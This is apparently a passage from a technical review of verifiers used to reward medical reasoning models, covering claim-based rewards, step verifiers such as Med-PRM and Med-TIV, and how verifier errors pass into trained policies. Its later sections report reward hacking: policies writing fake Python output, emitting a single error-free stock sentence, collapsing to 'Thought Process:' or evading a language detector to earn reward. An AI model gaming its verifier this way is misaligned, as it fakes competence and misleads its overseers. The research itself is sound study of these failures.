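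In a separate experiment, Dou and colleagues started from one partly trained model and compared three rewards. Training on the rubric alone produced the highest HealthBench score, about 68, but the hallucination rate rose to about 8%. This supports their account of M2, since rubric scores and false claims again rose together. A constant penalty lowered the hallucination rate but greatly reduced the HealthBench score. M3's reward lowered the rate to about 3.5% and kept the score at about 66.5.

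The comparison with a constant penalty is less convincing than the comparison with no penalty. The team doesn't report the value of α, and a smaller value might have done less damage. The team also introduced the claim weights and the variable penalty together, so the experiment can't show which of them preserved the score.

M3 probably learned little new medicine from the fact check. The team probed what the model appeared to know about each claim and compared this with what it had written. The two agreed for 88.3% of supported claims and 44.9% of refuted claims, and the figure for refuted claims was higher than before the fact check. Dou and colleagues conclude that M3 now contradicts its own knowledge less and that most of its remaining errors are honest mistakes. The rise in agreement fits the first conclusion, but the second goes too far because fewer than half of the refuted claims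 matched what the model appeared to know.

Baichuan announced M4, the successor to M3, in June 2026. Yang (2026), in *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4*, relays the hallucination rates Baichuan reported, which were 3.3% for M4, 3.8% for GPT-5.5 and 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. If Baichuan measured M4 the same way as M3, the hallucination rate fell by only 0.2 points.

### Clinical notes and the conversations behind them

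Claim checking is easier when a single document contains all the relevant facts. At Oracle, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. They used 1,000 conversations and set aside a fifth for testing.

GPT-4o first listed the claims in each conversation. During training, the policy wrote three notes per conversation, and a claim-checking tool called DocLens measured precision (the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports) and recall (the share of the conversation's claims that the note includes). The reward combines them:

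reward = 10 × (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

A note with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.7 scores 7.9. A note that includes only one of 20 possible true claims has perfect precision but scores less than 1, so saying little isn't rewarded. Diluting a note with outside facts doesn't raise its score either, because the conversation doesn't support them. Baichuan needed other defenses because nobody can list everything that a good answer to an open medical question might contain.

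| Test | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out conversations | Before GRPO | 84.4% | 64.6% |
| Held-out conversations | After GRPO | 89.9% | 69.2% |
| ACI-Bench | Before GRPO | 88.6% | 65.2% |
| ACI-Bench | After GRPO | 90.8% | 69.7% |

On the held-out conversations, the share of unsupported claims fell from 15.6% to 10.1%. The improvement was smaller on ACI-Bench, a set of conversations from a different source. Another version, which gave no reward unless the combined score reached 0.6, achieved nearly the same results after two passes through the data instead of three.

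This experiment did check individual statements, but only against the conversation, so it measured grounding and not medical truth.

Jhaveri and colleagues also used DocLens for both the reward and the main test, and their prompt told the model that its goal was to maximize the score. As a second check, they had GPT-5 compare notes from before and after training on ACI-Bench. GPT-5 counted fewer hallucinations after training and more often preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity. For factuality, it preferred the two sets of notes about equally often, although the paper's abstract reports a preference for the trained model.

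### Chest X-rays and the meaning of a "fact" reward

A verifier can compare a model's reasoning with reference reasoning instead of searching for evidence. *CheXPO-v2* (Liang, An and colleagues, 2025) did this for questions about chest X-rays. It used reinforcement learning to train Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model that reads images and had already been fine-tuned on such questions. GPT-4o wrote the reference reasoning from each question, its correct answer and the radiologist's report.

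A program extracts medical terms from both texts, such as "effusion" or "left lung", and relations between them, such as "effusion, located at, left lung". The match is the number of items the texts share divided by the number that appear in either. If the response mentions an opacity, the left lower lobe and an effusion, and the reference mentions only the first two, the terms match at 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. The full reward is

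reward = right answer + 0.5 × match in terms + 0.5 × match in relations

GPT-4o then compared the reasoning in test responses with the references. All percentages in the table are shares of all responses.

| Training | Right answer | Right answer and correct reasoning | Right answer but flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 75.2% | 44.0% | 31.2% |
| GRPO, answer only | 80.5% | 41.5% | 39.0% |
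| GRPO, answer and matching | 82.8% | 48.7% | 34.2% |

The answer-only reward raised accuracy by 5.3 points, but fewer responses had both a right answer and correct reasoning. The matching reward reversed that decline and gave the highest accuracy. Among responses with the right answer, 59% had correct reasoning after fine-tuning, 52% after GRPO with the answer-only reward, and 59% after GRPO with the matching reward. By this measure, GRPO with matching did not improve on fine-tuning alone.

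Liang and colleagues looked beyond answer accuracy, but they measured agreement with references written by GPT-4o, which also judged the responses. A response matches less well if it includes a true finding that the reference omits, and it gets a higher reward for repeating the reference's errors. No term type or relation in the paper records whether a finding is present or absent, so "effusion" and "no effusion" might count as a match.

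Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the word "fact" even more loosely in *MEDFACT-R1*. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no questions about medical images. Their GRPO reward had four parts: a correct answer, the required format, consistency between the reasoning and the answer, and a "fact reward". GPT-4 listed a few medical concepts for each question, and the fact reward gave a response 0.2 for each concept it reflected. For example, the concepts for "Does the chest radiograph show any signs of lung infection or congestion?" were lung infection, congestion and chest radiography.

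All three concepts are in the question, so a model could probably earn the points by repeating the question. A response that wrongly diagnoses an infection mentions the same concepts as one that correctly rules it out. The consistency reward doesn't fix this, because false reasoning can be consistent with the answer it leads to.

On a set of chest X-rays, adding the fact reward raised accuracy from 94.8% to 96.8%, and adding the consistency reward raised it to 97.6%. These scores depend only on whether the model answered yes or no correctly, though the paper describes the gains as "factual accuracy". The precision it reports is the share of "yes" answers that were right, not the share of claims that were true. Li and colleagues show a few sample explanations but don't count the true and false statements in them, so we can't tell from their results whether the fact reward made the explanations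 more factual.

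## Verifiers that mark the reasoning step by step

A step verifier, also called a process reward model, reads the reasoning in order and marks each step. It can reject a false fact, a true fact that doesn't apply to the patient, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the earlier steps. A claim checker judges each statement on its own, so it can pass a list of true statements that don't support the conclusion.

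A model can give the right answer even when its reasoning contains many errors. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a study in which a model diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis with 95% accuracy, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its chains of thought. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) constructed an example in which the reasoning invents a blood test result at step 5, relies on it in steps 8 and 9, and still names the right tumor.

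### What a step verifier needs

Suppose a model explains its answer to the mountain sickness question in four steps.

| Step | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 1. The traveler wants to prevent acute mountain sickness. | True |
| 2. Acetazolamide blocks beta receptors. | False |
| 3. Blocking beta receptors prevents mountain sickness. | False |
| 4. The answer is therefore acetazolamide. | Right answer, but it rests on steps 2 and 3 |

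To mark these steps, a verifier needs a rule for dividing the text. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical reasoning, starts a new step at each numbered line, or at each paragraph if there are no numbers. If the model had written everything in one paragraph, this rule would put a right answer and a false explanation in the same step. *Intern-Med* (2026) avoids the problem by training its model on examples with clearly separated steps. Each step does one thing, such as comparing two diagnoses, and the reasoning includes the medical knowledge it relies on.

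The verifier also needs enough medical knowledge to mark step 2 as false. It usually learns to mark from examples with labeled steps. Expert labels are expensive, so developers of mathematics models often generate labels automatically. They have a model finish the reasoning several times from a given step, and the step gets a good label if those attempts reach the right answer.

This works poorly for the mountain sickness example. After writing step 2, a model will probably still answer "acetazolamide", so the false step would get a good label. On a hard question, a sound step can get a bad label because the model can't finish the reasoning.

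### Med-PRM

In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model with access to medical sources to label the steps. For each question, a search program retrieved 100 passages from each of four sources (clinical guidelines, textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls and a collection on rare diseases) and kept the 32 most relevant overall. The verifier had room for only 3,072 tokens of these passages, an average of 96 tokens each, so its input probably left out some of them.

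The search query combined the question with one whole chain of reasoning, and the verifier judged every step against the same passages. During training, the query used a chain that had reached the right answer. At test time, it used a randomly chosen chain, so the search could return passages about the wrong disease.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash received the passages, the question and the correct answer, and labeled each reasoning step 1 or 0. It labeled chains of reasoning for about 11,700 exam questions, which cost about $20. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then learned to predict the labels without seeing the correct answer.

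In one example, a patient with an overactive thyroid has double vision and eye pain. The first two steps correctly link the symptoms to the thyroid disease, but step 5 wrongly gives the cause as an overactive sympathetic nervous system, and the final answer is wrong. According to a retrieved passage, an autoimmune reaction causes the symptoms. Gemini marked the first two steps as correct and steps 5 and 6 as wrong, as medical experts did. The automatic method gave the first two steps low scores because the steps after them led to the wrong answer.

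One physician and two medical students also labeled 180 steps from six questions. The correlation between their labels and Gemini's was 0.74 on the easier questions and 0.71 on the harder ones, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation between their labels and the automatic ones fell to 0.34 or less on the harder questions. This supports using Gemini, but there were only three harder questions. The comparison also tested the labels Gemini made with the correct answer in view, not the trained verifier's marks.

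Yun and colleagues print only one labeling prompt, in which they ask Gemini to assess "wrong solutions". They don't say whether they used the same prompt for reasoning chains that reached the right answer. Med-PRM may therefore have learned little from its training labels about false premises behind right answers.

Med-PRM estimates the probability that each step is right, and the lowest estimate becomes the score of the whole chain. If the four steps above scored 0.95, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the chain would score 0.2. Yun and colleagues had a model answer each question 64 times. They then picked either the highest-scoring chain or the answer whose chains had the largest total score. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests for the original Llama model and a version fine-tuned on chains that Med-PRM had scored highly.

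| How the answer was chosen | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Majority vote among 64 | 70.0% | 70.8% |
| Highest-scoring chain | 72.4% | 72.7% |
| Largest total score | 72.7% | 73.5% |

Majority voting produced two thirds of the original model's gain, and Med-PRM contributed up to 2.7 points. With Meerkat, a medical model the same size as the original, Med-PRM reached 80.35% on MedQA.

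### Choosing answers and training on the marks

Yun and colleagues used Med-PRM to choose among finished answers and to select examples for supervised fine-tuning, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model was 1.9 points worse than the original when each answered once. Their reported gain of more than 10 points on MedQA comes from comparing the fine-tuned model, with 64 attempts and a verifier, to the original model's average single attempt.

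A verifier's success at choosing among a model's answers doesn't show that its scores would make a good reward. Choosing well only requires the verifier to score right answers above wrong ones among responses the model already writes. Training shifts the model toward any response that scores highly, including those the verifier wrongly accepts.

The exam score also does not show that the verifier catches false explanations of right answers. If Med-PRM rejected the beta-receptor chain and picked another chain that ended in "acetazolamide", the exam score would stay the same. If no other chain gave that answer, the score would fall.

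Zheng and colleagues, at Alibaba, tested how accurate the marks are. Their benchmark pairs a sound chain of reasoning with a flawed one for each of 6,500 questions, and 86 physicians reviewed the data. On the flawed chains, Med-PRM caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but, judging from the published scores, also rejected about 60% of the correct ones. GPT-5.4, given only instructions, caught 79% of the wrong steps and rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. The errors were planted, so both models might do better or worse on errors that models make naturally.

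Zheng and colleagues also trained their own verifier, which caught 75.7% of the wrong steps and rejected only 4.8% of the correct ones. But picking the answer with the highest-scoring chain out of 64 did worse than a majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by the verifier's scores helped in all six, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

### Med-TIV, a verifier trained to search

Med-PRM judges all the reasoning against one fixed set of passages. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* introduced Med-TIV, which can search PubMed abstracts or textbooks repeatedly to check doubtful points as it critiques the reasoning. It then gives a single verdict on the whole chain, not a separate mark for each step.

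Its developers trained the verifier itself by reinforcement learning, with Dr. GRPO. The reward is

reward = correct verdict × format

The first term is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the output follows the required layout, 0.25 if it contains too many answer markers, and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on whether the searches were useful or the comments were true.

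Before each round of training, the verifier judged each candidate chain eight times. The developers discarded chains whose eight judgments all earned the same reward, since these provided no training signal, and drew new ones until they had 20,000, balanced between chains labeled correct and incorrect. A second round of training raised accuracy on MedQA by only 0.6 points.

They then tested the verifier, Med-TIV, on up to 32 answers per question from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They discarded the answers whose reasoning Med-TIV marked wrong and took a vote among the rest to choose the final answer. MedS3 in the table is an earlier medical step verifier.

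| Verifier | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU, medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single answer | 61.0% | 56.6% | 77.0% | 12.2% |
| MedS3 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 12.9% |
| Med-PRM | 70.0% | 62.4% | 81.0% | 13.5% |
| Med-TIV | 75.3% | 64.7% | 85.6% | 16.0% |

Med-TIV scored about 9 points higher on MedQA than an ordinary majority vote, which scored 66.4%. With four answers per question, Med-TIV reached 72.1%, more than Med-PRM did with 32. The 32% improvement the paper reports on MedXpertQA is a gain of 3.9 points on an exam where guessing scores about 10%.

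The benefit nearly disappeared with a stronger model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, which scored 75.3% on MedQA with majority voting and 76.0% with Med-TIV. Search also contributed less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. In a separate comparison on MedQA, a verifier trained without search brought the smaller Qwen model to 69.6%, and search raised this to 70.5%.

A more serious doubt concerns the labels, which come from Med-PRM's training data. Med-TIV's developers used one label for each whole chain and describe these labels as human-annotated. But Yun and colleagues describe no human labeling of whole chains, so the label probably records only whether the final answer matched the key. If so, a chain that correctly recommended acetazolamide but called it a beta blocker would have been labeled error-free, and Med-TIV would have been rewarded for accepting it. The exam results can't settle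 this, because they also depend only on final answers.

Med-TIV has also been tested only as a way to choose answers. The models that wrote the answers never trained on its verdicts.

### Training a policy on step marks

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, trained models on marks for each reasoning step, using open-ended questions about medical images. They first had GPT-5-mini mark every sentence of reasoning from four existing models. The earlier the first invalid sentence came, the more likely the final answer was to be wrong. Among wrong answers, more of the later sentences were also invalid when the first error came early.

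In one example from Jung and colleagues, a model mistakes a liver for lung tissue at the start, and everything it writes afterward describes a lung. They call this a failure cascade. A difficult image could cause both early and later errors, so the pattern doesn't prove that one causes the other, but in this example the later errors clearly follow from the first.

Their method, MRPO (Medical Reasoning-aware Policy Optimization), uses this reward:

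reward = similarity to the right answer + share of valid steps − length penalty

The length penalty applies to responses with fewer than 4 or more than 10 steps. MRPO calculates an advantage for each response as GRPO does. If the final answer is wrong, it then replaces that advantage with a separate one for each step:

invalid step: −e^(1 − (k − 1) ÷ (K − 1)) × size of the advantage

valid step: +1 × size of the advantage

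Here k is the step's position and K is the number of steps. In a five-step response with an advantage of −1, an invalid first step gets −2.72, an invalid third step gets −1.65 and an invalid last step gets −1. A valid step gets +1, so training reinforces a correct observation even in a response whose final answer is wrong. If the final answer is right, every step keeps the ordinary GRPO advantage.

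Jung and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 13,381 questions. Averaged over eight tests, MRPO beat GRPO by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Jung and colleagues also included the step marks in GRPO's reward, so this comparison tests MRPO's extra penalty for early errors. It doesn't show what step marks add to an answer-only reward.

Even that small gain is uncertain, because they trained each version only once. They also tested five ways of penalizing invalid steps, using two of the models. Only the formula above beat ordinary GRPO, and two milder penalties that also penalized early steps more heavily did worse.

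The effect on the reasoning looks much larger. Before training, 58.6% of responses with an invalid step had their first error in the early part of the reasoning. That share fell to 21.6% after GRPO and 13.4% after MRPO. Two other judge models found the same order but a smaller difference between GRPO and MRPO. However, these percentages cover only responses with errors, so they don't show that fewer responses contained errors. GPT-5-mini was also instructed to accept an opening sentence that correctly identifies the type of image, so a policy could delay its first error by starting with "This is a chest X-ray."

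*Beyond Outcome Verification* comes closer to isolating the effect of marking each step. It trains a model to assess the risk of bias in medical studies. Guidelines for this task spell out the criteria and the path to a decision, so fixed rules can check the intermediate steps without a judge model. Training on these marks produced an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) 6.5% higher than training on the outcome alone. This is good evidence that step marks can help when the rules are clear, but few diagnoses follow such a fixed path.

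### Where step marks go wrong

Most medical reasoning needs a judge, and even physicians disagree about individual steps. In a blinded sample from *MedPRMBench*, two physicians agreed on 84.7% of steps. If their disagreements were independent, they would agree on every step of an eight-step chain only about a quarter of the time. The real figure should be higher, because disagreements probably cluster in difficult chains. But Med-PRM scores a response by its lowest-scoring step, so one step wrongly marked low is enough to give a sound response a low score.

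Physician review improves the labels. Without it, the share of wrong steps that Zheng and colleagues' verifier caught fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of sound chains it wrongly flagged rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. But the researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 questions on which the correction didn't get that support. This may have removed some of the cases in which the physician was right and the models were wrong.

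Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because there is no sentence to mark. The same verifier caught 97.5% of steps with a wrong quantity, but only 53.4% of steps missing a prerequisite and 68.8% of steps missing a safety check. Training on its marks would give a policy a comparatively weak incentive to ask about an allergy before recommending a drug.

Correct reasoning can also include steps that the labels don't cover. *MedCoast* (2026) notes that clinical reasoning draws on several sources of evidence and has a less fixed order than mathematical reasoning. Jung and colleagues' judge compares each step with one reference explanation, but it also accepts a step that contributes directly to the right answer. If the reference explained only how acetazolamide works, the step "Dexamethasone also prevents mountain sickness" could fail both tests, even though it is true and medically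 relevant.

The second test is meant to allow for such alternative routes, but it also lets false steps pass. The judge is told to count any mention of the right answer as a contribution, and a step needs to pass only one test. The judge could therefore mark the false step "Acetazolamide blocks beta receptors" as valid because it names the right answer.

Even if the judge marked a false step invalid, MRPO would not penalize that step separately when the final answer was right. The mark would slightly lower the reward for the whole response, and the true and false steps would still share one advantage. Jung and colleagues tried applying the step penalties to right answers as well, but accuracy fell by 1.2 points on one model and 1.8 on another. They don't report whether the explanations became more accurate, which would matter more for factual consistency.

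A policy can also score well by sounding medical or by using fewer reasoning steps. Step verifiers can respond to surface wording, and *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* instructs its judge to ignore confidence, hedging and tone. When Jung and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty for each invalid step, the policy shortened its reasoning to an average of 1.4 steps, which left fewer steps to get wrong.

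They also tried Med-PRM as the step verifier during training. With MRPO, one model's average score was 26.8% before training, 24.3% after training with Med-PRM and 29.1% after training with GPT-5-mini. A second model scored 23.4% before training, 23.2% with Med-PRM and 26.8% with GPT-5-mini. Med-PRM reads only text and couldn't see the images, so this was an unfair test of its medical judgment. Still, it shows that a verifier that chooses well among written exam answers can be useless or harmful as a reward for a different task.

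Even a more accurate verifier would leave gaps in what the language model knows. *MedCoast* examined 50 chains of reasoning that a model had produced with guidance from a step verifier. Among the wrong answers, the most common problem was that the model lacked the medical knowledge it needed. The verifier could steer the model toward the better steps among those it proposed, but couldn't supply a fact missing from all of them.

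## How verifier errors pass into the trained model

Every verifier described so far sometimes accepts a bad response or rejects a good one, and training uses its score even when it is wrong. The damage depends partly on how often the verifier makes these mistakes, but more on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

### False positives, false negatives and J

The false-positive rate (FP) is the share of bad responses that a verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate (FN) is the share of good responses that it rejects. Suppose that rewards are 1 and 0 and that the errors are random, so that only a response's being good or bad affects its chance of a wrong mark. A good response then earns 1 − FN on average and a bad one earns FP. If a share s of the responses to a question is good, the mean reward is

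mean reward = s × (1 − FN) + (1 − s) × FP = FP + s × (1 − FP − FN)

The last bracket is called J, or Youden's index. Subtracting the mean reward gives the average advantages, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

good response: (1 − FN) − mean reward = J × (1 − s)

bad response: FP − mean reward = −J × s

Random errors shrink both advantages by the factor J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier. If half of the answers to the mountain sickness question are right, a perfect verifier gives the right answers an average advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. A verifier that accepts 10% of the wrong answers and rejects 20% of the right ones has a J of 0.7, so the advantages shrink to +0.35 and −0.35. The policy still moves toward acetazolamide, but more slowly.

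If J is zero, the verifier is equally likely to accept a right answer and a wrong one, so training on its marks favors neither. If J is negative, it is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, and training makes the policy worse. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages but not their sign.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions in *Rate or Fate?* by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and randomly changing some of the marks. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

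| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Their theory predicts that random errors slow learning without changing where it ends, so with a J of 0.5 the policy needs about twice as many steps. The experiment stopped after two passes through the data, while the noisy runs were still behind, so it doesn't confirm that they catch up. The prediction also assumes no drift penalty. Rad and colleagues show that with one, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point closer to the starting model. Chen and colleagues trained HuatuoGPT-o1 with such a penalty, so longer training might not have made up for their verifier's errors.

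The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 did not train the model equally well. One likely reason is the division by the standard deviation, which magnifies rare rewards. When most answers are wrong, a verifier that only errs by rejecting correct answers gives few rewards, so each one has a larger effect. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found a gap of similar size, also in code. The best test score was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. Each figure comes from one run, and the paper warns that such swaps don't show that either type of error is generally preferable.

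### Two verifiers with 94.5% accuracy

Suppose that two verifiers each mark 1,000 responses, half of them right.

| | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 10% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Right answers rejected | 50 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| J | 0.89 | 0.89 |

If the errors are random, the two verifiers should train a model about equally well. But suppose the lenient verifier's 50 false positives are all responses that list every drug in the question. Such a list contains "acetazolamide", so it matches the reference answer, but it is no use to a traveler who needs to know which drug to take.

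A response with the list always earns a reward of 1, while an ordinary response earns it only about half the time, so training makes the list more common. Once every response contains the list, the false-positive rate is 100% and J has fallen to zero or below, which the J of 0.89 measured at the start did not predict. All the rewards in a group are then the same, so they can't correct the policy.

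The strict verifier's errors are less harmful. If it rejects right answers that use the brand name Diamox, the policy can learn to write "acetazolamide" and lose nothing. Its five false positives could also share a feature that the policy learns to produce, but training has fewer chances to reinforce a feature that rarely appears.

Reporting only accuracy leaves out this difference. HuatuoGPT-o1's verifier was also 94.5% accurate during reinforcement learning, but its developers gave no breakdown by type of error. Accuracy also depends on how many of the responses are right. If a model solves 12.8% of the problems, the two verifiers with a J of 0.3 in Rad and colleagues' experiment would be 91% and 39% accurate. Accuracy can still set a rough minimum for a verifier, since Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 review cites a comparison in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse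 and those with 92% or more improved it.

### Errors the policy cannot trigger

Models can learn despite many random errors in their rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics using PPO. They reversed every reward on a random 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. The model's best score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, was 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When they reversed half of the rewards, which makes J zero, training failed.

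Llama-3.1-8B was much more sensitive to reward errors. Reversing 30% of the rewards reduced its score to zero, although J was still 0.4, twice as high as in the Qwen run that succeeded. J alone therefore doesn't predict how much error a model can tolerate. This matters for medicine because HuatuoGPT-o1 and AlphaMed both started from Llama 3.1. Both improved on exams, so Llama can learn from mostly correct rewards, but it may tolerate fewer errors than the Qwen results suggest.

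Qwen's resilience may also be poor evidence of how much verifier error is acceptable, because any reward seems to work on these tests. Lv and colleagues trained it again with a reward that ignored the answer and only counted phrases such as "we know that". It still reached 70.2%, though the score later dropped because the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a mathematical Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. That model had probably seen many of the problems before, since it could complete more than half of them word for word when given the first 60% of the text.

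Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen on open-ended questions, with a learned reward model scoring each response's helpfulness. Training with reward models that were 85% and 75% accurate gave similar results, but training with one that was 65% accurate gave clearly worse results. Open-ended questions are closer to medical explanations than mathematics is, but the evaluation measured helpfulness, not whether the statements were true.

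Real verifiers often make the same mistake on the same question. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming problems whose tests were too weak to catch some faulty programs. The share of false positives did not grow during training, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on new problems was almost unaffected. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable group of problems. A verifier can therefore regularly reward errors on certain questions even when average accuracy barely changes.

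Wrong answer keys do more damage. Zhu and Kang, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Earlier research had found smaller losses. According to a summary published by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), the supposedly all-wrong data in that research still contained many right answers.

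These mistakes resemble errors in a medical answer key more closely than random reversals do, because a wrong or outdated medical answer is usually one that a model could plausibly give. If the key listed digoxin for mountain sickness, the verifier would reject "acetazolamide" and accept "digoxin" every time. J would be negative on that question, even if its average across questions were high, and training would teach the model a false fact.

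### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, which a program can mark without mistakes, and measured how often the models' answers were actually correct.

| Verifier's error | Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |
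|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen lost about 3 points when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but became unable to do the task when the verifier accepted every response containing the word "python". The word itself was harmless, but it usually appeared in what looked like a Python program followed by an invented result, so the policy learned to write that. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic. Accuracy stopped improving because every response now earned the full reward, but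 the model kept much of what it had learned.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing the trigger. It is negative if those responses are wrong more often than the rest. Rewarding a trigger with a negative conditional advantage teaches the policy to do the task badly if the trigger is common enough at the start. "Let me verify" initially appeared in 5.9% of responses and "reason step by" in 12.8%, and their conditional advantages were almost the same, at −0.14 and −0.13. Training with "Let me verify" as the trigger ended at 89% accuracy because the phrase disappeared. Training with "reason step by" ended at 2%, with the model repeating its instructions instead of answering.

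A verifier that ruins one policy can therefore be safe for another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the flaw had no effect on it. The same model did collapse with verifiers that accepted near misses, probably because it could already produce nearly right answers. It did not collapse when those verifiers allowed only a tiny margin.

A verifier that makes fewer errors can also do more harm if those errors are one-sided. When the verifier accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, it made fewer errors than when it accepted both, but it pushed the policy consistently in one direction and final accuracy was lower. A medical verifier that accepted slightly high doses but rejected low ones could have the same effect.

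False negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its responses with repeated words that made the language detector misclassify them. Both models then improved at arithmetic. But random false negatives could still do harm. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's right answers at random, OLMo ended training at about 80% accuracy.

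A language model that serves as a judge can have such flaws without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which stock opening phrases could fool the judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as just "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

A model can also learn to get high scores from a step verifier while solving few problems. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, using a step verifier's score as the only reward. The score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the model never solved more than about 4% of the problems.

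They then tested it on the following year's problems and had another model reword its solutions without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average score from the step verifier |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Rewording ordinary solutions hardly changed the scores a larger version of the verifier gave them, so the policy had probably learned a style that the verifier favored. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% of the gain to content, but accuracy was near zero, so that part can't reflect many more solved problems.

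A second step verifier scored each solution by its worst step, as Med-PRM does. The policy soon wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which earned a perfect score because it contains no error. The same verifier had resisted a direct search for text that would fool it, so passing such a test doesn't make a verifier safe to train on. The experiment was an unusually hard test of both verifiers, because the model could solve almost none of the problems and so had few ways to raise its reward without exploiting verifier errors. A medical policy is in the same situation on cases far beyond its ability.

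### Error rates that change during training

Developers usually measure a verifier's accuracy once, on responses from an early version of the policy or from another model. As the policy improves, it makes fewer obvious mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder for the verifier to catch.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge the answers without an answer key. Verifiers caught the errors of weak models more easily than those of strong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Its false-positive rate was therefore 32% for the weak model and 83% for the strong one, so J would be positive for the strong model only if the verifier accepted more than 83% of that model's right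 answers.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one model through training, so the rates might change less in practice. A verifier with a reference answer should also be less affected, because it can reject "digoxin" however persuasive the model's argument is. Verifiers that judge explanations usually have no complete reference, and a capable model's false explanation of how acetazolamide works may sound much like a true one.

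The verifiers were also more likely to reject correct answers to hard problems. According to figures that Gupta and Joshi quote, the verifiers rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. A policy trained on these judgments would get the least credit for solving hard problems, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that developers report false positives and false negatives separately, measured on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. They also recommend tracking a trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward. If the reward rises while that measure stays flat, the policy is probably exploiting the verifier.

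### General remedies and their limits

If the errors are random and their rates are known, developers can correct for them:

corrected reward = (reward − FP) ÷ J

With the strict verifier above, an accepted response receives a reward of 0.99 ÷ 0.89 = 1.11 and a rejected one receives −0.01. The average reward is exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Developers have to apply the correction after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because that division would otherwise cancel it. The formula also magnifies chance variation when J is small.

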